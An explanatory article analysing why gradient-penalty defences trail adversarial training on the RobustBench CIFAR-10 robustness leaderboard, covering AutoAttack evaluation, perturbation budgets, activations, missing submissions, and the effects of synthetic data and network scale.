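In April 2026, the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 network trained with a sensitivity penalty was 69th of 99 on RobustBench, almost 21 points of robust accuracy behind the leader. With the same network and data, penalties have usually been only 2 to 13 points behind adversarial training, and the 69th-place network beat PGD training in the paper that introduced it. Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than the penalty.

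### How RobustBench ranks models

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built the leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (2021) because thousands of papers had proposed defences, and it was often unclear which ones improved robustness and which only weakened the usual attacks. Each leaderboard therefore fixes one dataset and one perturbation budget. For ℓ∞ attacks, the budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which are established values small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

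AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones. The leaderboard's maintainers run this evaluation themselves. If Square Attack, which comes last, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, AutoAttack prints a warning, because a gradient-free attack shouldn't add much if the gradient attacks are working. Anyone can also report a stronger attack on a listed model, and the model is then ranked by its lowest known accuracy. One network has the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 75.28%, but ranks second because an attack adapted to it lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

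A model has to meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image.
- It doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying.

Croce and colleagues chose these conditions to exclude designs that make standard attacks fail without making the model robust. All of the conditions allow sensitivity penalties, which change the training but still produce an ordinary network. A new entry also needs a public paper and the trained weights, which the authors can share privately.

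The RobustBench leaderboard lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy, architecture, venue and any extra data, but not training compute. A method that saves compute, whether through a penalty or a faster attack, therefore doesn't rank any higher for it. In the standings of 2 April 2026, the three CIFAR-10 entries noted as focusing on fast adversarial training ranked 78th, 80th and 82nd.

### The leading networks

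The table shows the top five CIFAR-10 entries on that date. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a standard ResNet.

| Rank | Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 2 | The same network with an added filtering step (MeanSparse) | 300 million | 93.60 | 73.10 |
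| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |

All five networks come from adversarial training. RobustBench doesn't list which loss each model was trained with, but in 2021 Croce and colleagues observed that the best entries were still variants of PGD training and TRADES, improved by extra data, early stopping and weight averaging.

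The networks now in fourth and fifth place were the top two in early 2024. Each was trained with 1,000 synthetic images for every one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the first and third entries, raised the ratio to 6,000 to one. RobustBench doesn't count synthetic images as extra data, so it lists the leader as a model trained without extra data.

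The leader also has higher clean accuracy than most of the penalised CIFAR-10 networks, including Finlay and Oberman's best one (90.98%). On CIFAR-100, the top RobustBench entry is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. It has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the adversarially trained ImageNet networks that RobustBench offered in 2024. The best was a Swin-L, a larger version of Swin-B, with 78.53% clean accuracy and 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack. They described its training recipe as the state of the art at the time, and the best result may have improved since.

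### Where the penalties stand

Four CIFAR-10 leaderboard entries come from papers that propose a sensitivity penalty: the local-linearity penalty LLR, FGSM training with GradAlign, CURE, and Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks (JARN), which trains a network's input derivatives to look like a natural image. The table compares the robust accuracy each paper reported with the AutoAttack figure, and includes the original PGD and TRADES networks for reference. Croce and Hein also evaluated a smaller CURE network that isn't on the leaderboard.

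| Method | Network | Clean | Paper's own figure | AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 | 67 |
| LLR | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28 | 52.81 | 52.84 | 69 |
| PGD adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 79 |
| GradAlign with FGSM | PreActResNet-18 | 79.84 | 47.58 | 43.93 | 80 |
| CURE | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11 | 41.4 | 38.50 | 87 |
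| CURE | ResNet-18 | 80.41 | 36.3 | 33.70 | not listed |
| JARN | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79 | 15.5 | 0.26 | 97 |

RobustBench lists its CURE network as a ResNet-18, but this label is probably a mistake. Croce and Hein list the same network as a WideResNet-28-10, and its clean accuracy matches the one the CURE paper reports for that architecture.

The original adversarial training networks are almost as far from the top as the penalties. LLR is two places below TRADES and ten above PGD training. An older copy of the RobustBench list, with entries up to November 2020, had TRADES in 19th place out of 46, LLR in 21st and CURE in 35th. The list has since grown by 53 entries, nearly all of them ranked above these three, so TRADES and LLR have each dropped 48 places and CURE 52. The question is why adversarial training kept improving and the penalties didn't.

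### Claims that fell under stronger attacks

Overstated results explain little of why the two best-known penalties, CURE and LLR, rarely rank near the top. AutoAttack lowered CURE's reported robust accuracy by 2.9 points on the larger network and 2.6 on the smaller one, compared with 3.0 for PGD training and 3.35 for TRADES. LLR was the only one of Croce and Hein's 49 models whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower, because Qin and colleagues had already tested it with their strong multi-targeted attack.

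The 15.5% robust accuracy reported in JARN's own paper would already put it near the bottom. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts lowered its accuracy to 1.89%, so breaking it didn't require AutoAttack's more unusual components. Croce and Hein had to retrain the network from the published code, which could explain some of the difference.

SOAR isn't on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and its collapse under targeted APGD explains why it never became a leading method. It was also overconfident, which is unusual for a robust network. Most of the ℓ∞ models that Croce and colleagues collected were considerably less confident than their accuracy warranted. Only an undefended network and one trained to maximise its margins were overconfident.

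Adversarial training papers have overstated their results too. Of the 13 models that lost more than ten points of robust accuracy in Croce and Hein's tests, JARN was the only one with a sensitivity penalty. Several others were variants of adversarial training, one of which fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Stronger attacks have thus removed weak defences of several kinds from the upper part of the leaderboard.

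### The fixed budget

In both the Swin-B results and Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results, the gap between penalties and adversarial training widens with the perturbation budget. This is direct evidence that the standard leaderboard budgets are unfavourable to penalties. The gap is not widest at those budgets, however, since on Swin-B it kept growing beyond 4/255.

A smaller perturbation budget would bring the penalties closer to adversarial training without putting them ahead. On Swin-B, adversarial training was still slightly ahead at 1/255. The effect on rank would depend on how close together the scores are in that part of the leaderboard. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 4.25 points separate 49th place from 69th, but the same gap at the top covers only the first six places.

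The budget therefore explains a difference of several points, which can move a method many places in the middle of the leaderboard, but not a 21-point gap, particularly for LLR, which beat its own PGD baseline at 8/255.

### ReLU networks

Early penalty papers mostly used ReLU networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the exact gradient-norm penalty on ImageNet with a ReLU ResNet-50, and it failed. They note that earlier researchers had worried about ReLU's non-differentiable gradients but hadn't measured their effect.

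The leaderboard entries only partly fit this explanation. The highest-ranked penalty, LLR, used the smooth activation softplus. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed CURE with ReLU networks in mind, and it ranks 18 places lower. Qin and colleagues' own CURE network, which used softplus, was 7 points more accurate under their multi-targeted attack than the published CURE network is under AutoAttack. The two attacks are similar in strength, so most of that gap probably reflects a difference in robustness. The activation could explain it, but the network and the training recipe also changed.

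Even with softplus, CURE trailed PGD training, and adversarial training can also use smooth activations. For example, the 26th entry on the CIFAR-10 list, with 61.55% robust accuracy, is a WideResNet-28-10 with an adjustable version of SiLU.

There is strong evidence on ImageNet that ReLU makes an exact gradient-norm penalty less effective. It is still conjecture that ReLU also kept penalties low on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, because GradAlign, CURE and LLR use other kinds of penalty. Training a large network with smooth activations, an exact gradient-norm penalty and a modern CIFAR-10 recipe would test this directly.

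### Models that nobody submitted

Many penalty-trained networks aren't on the CIFAR-10 list. Their authors may not have submitted them, though a model can appear without being submitted. Croce and Hein collected the first models themselves. They used public weights where they could (as with LLR), asked authors for others (CURE) and retrained some networks from published code (JARN). The early list had gaps because some authors didn't reply or couldn't provide a model, but these gaps affected defences of all kinds.

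The missing networks' own results show where they would have ranked in April 2026:

| Network | Best available robust accuracy | Place it would take |
|---|---|---|
| J-SIGR, ResNet-20 | 57.6 (PGD-7 only) | 44th at best |
| GradAlign with FGSM, ResNet-18 (Pan and Yao) | 47.99 | 77th |
| ELLE-A with FGSM, PreActResNet-18 | 44.32 | 79th |
| Finite-difference penalty, ResNeXt-34 | 41.31 (four attacks) | 85th at best |
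| Gradient-norm penalty, PreActResNet-18 | 39.60 | 87th |
| SOAR, ResNet-10 | 18.25 (targeted APGD) | 94th at best |

"At best" marks results from weaker tests than the full AutoAttack, and J-SIGR's place is the least reliable.

Missing submissions can therefore explain why the leaderboard has few penalties, but not why none rank near the top. Even on a complete list, LLR would be the leading penalty unless J-SIGR's claim held up under AutoAttack. Researchers who expect to rank around 80th plausibly have little reason to submit, particularly when their method's main advantage is compute, but nobody seems to have asked them.

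### Data and network size

The leaderboard contains several groups of adversarially trained networks, with each group from a single paper, that show the importance of data and network size. In the table, the two 2020 rows come from one paper, the three 2021 rows from another, and the two 2023 rows from a third.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
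| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra data from outside the training set | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million synthetic | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 92.44 | 67.31 |
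| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |

In 2020, extra data raised the robust accuracy of the same WideResNet-70-16 by 8.7 points. With 100 million synthetic images, moving from the smallest network to the largest added 7.6 points. Image quality also seems to matter. The 2023 WideResNet-28-10 used a fifth as many synthetic images as the 2021 one, but its robust accuracy was 3.9 points higher. The 2023 paper used better image generators, although other parts of the training setup may have changed too.

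Better training methods raised robust accuracy even with the same network and no additional images. On WideResNet-34-10, the best entry rose from 44.04% with the original PGD training to 53.08% with TRADES and 58.04% with a 2022 method.

None of the four penalty-based entries used extra data or synthetic images. The leading network also has about nine times as many weights as LLR's, by a rough count that scales with depth and the square of width. Without additional images, the adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 was only 4.3 points more robust than LLR, and its network was much larger. The other 16.6 points of LLR's gap to the leader come from gains that adversarial training made with additional images, larger networks and better recipes, which is the best-supported explanation for why the leading entries rank so high.

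It is unknown whether a penalty would gain as much from the same resources. Of the penalty experiments compared so far, the Swin-B one comes closest to using a leading recipe, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained on ordinary ImageNet images and didn't try the larger Swin-L. Among the public adversarially trained models, Swin-L was 3.4 points more robust than Swin-B. The penalised Swin-B was 8 points behind that Swin-L, so more than half of the gap came from the method and the rest from the network's size.

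A penalty could rank quite high on CIFAR-10 if its gap to PGD adversarial training stayed the same at a larger scale, but nobody knows whether it would. A penalised version of the leading network would rank seventh if it lost the 4.54 points measured on Swin-B. If it lost 12.67 points, Finlay and Oberman's gap at 8/255, its robust accuracy would be 61.04%, level with the present 27th place. Both positions are far above LLR's 69th.

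More training images could shift the comparison in either direction. They might help a penalty more than they help adversarial training, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' measurements of gradient norms suggest that penalties overfit to clean training images. But adversarial training also overfits badly, so it would benefit too. Even with more images, a penalty at the clean image doesn't control the loss further away, where the penalised Swin-B did worse than the adversarially trained one.

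The penalty's lower compute could matter more when synthetic images are available. On a fixed dataset, extra passes over the same images soon lead to overfitting. A generator can keep supplying new images, so training is limited by compute instead. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports a run that used only synthetic images, saw each one once, and beat the previous best result, which had relied on real images. With the same compute, a gradient-norm penalty using 5 network passes per update could process 4.4 times as many images in such a run as PGD-10 training, which uses 22.

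Those additional images alone would probably not close the gap. Between fifth place and first, the number of synthetic images grew sixfold and the network became about a third deeper, but robust accuracy rose by only 3.0 points. Even if the images produced that entire gain, it would be smaller than the penalty's deficit on Swin-B. The estimate is rough because the number of different images isn't the same as the number processed during training, and a larger network might be a better use of the compute.

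The division of compute between network size and number of images also has to be tuned. The 2024 paper fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, dataset size and image quality, to 238 training runs totaling more than 10²² arithmetic operations. According to the formulas, the previous leader's network was too large for its training compute, and a better division reached the same robustness with 20% fewer operations. The best division for a penalty could be different, since each image takes less compute and robustness may depend differently on network size.

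The same formulas predict that current methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to reach human-level robustness through more compute alone. Adversarial training's lead from scale may therefore grow more slowly from here, giving penalties more time to catch up if someone trained them with comparable resources.
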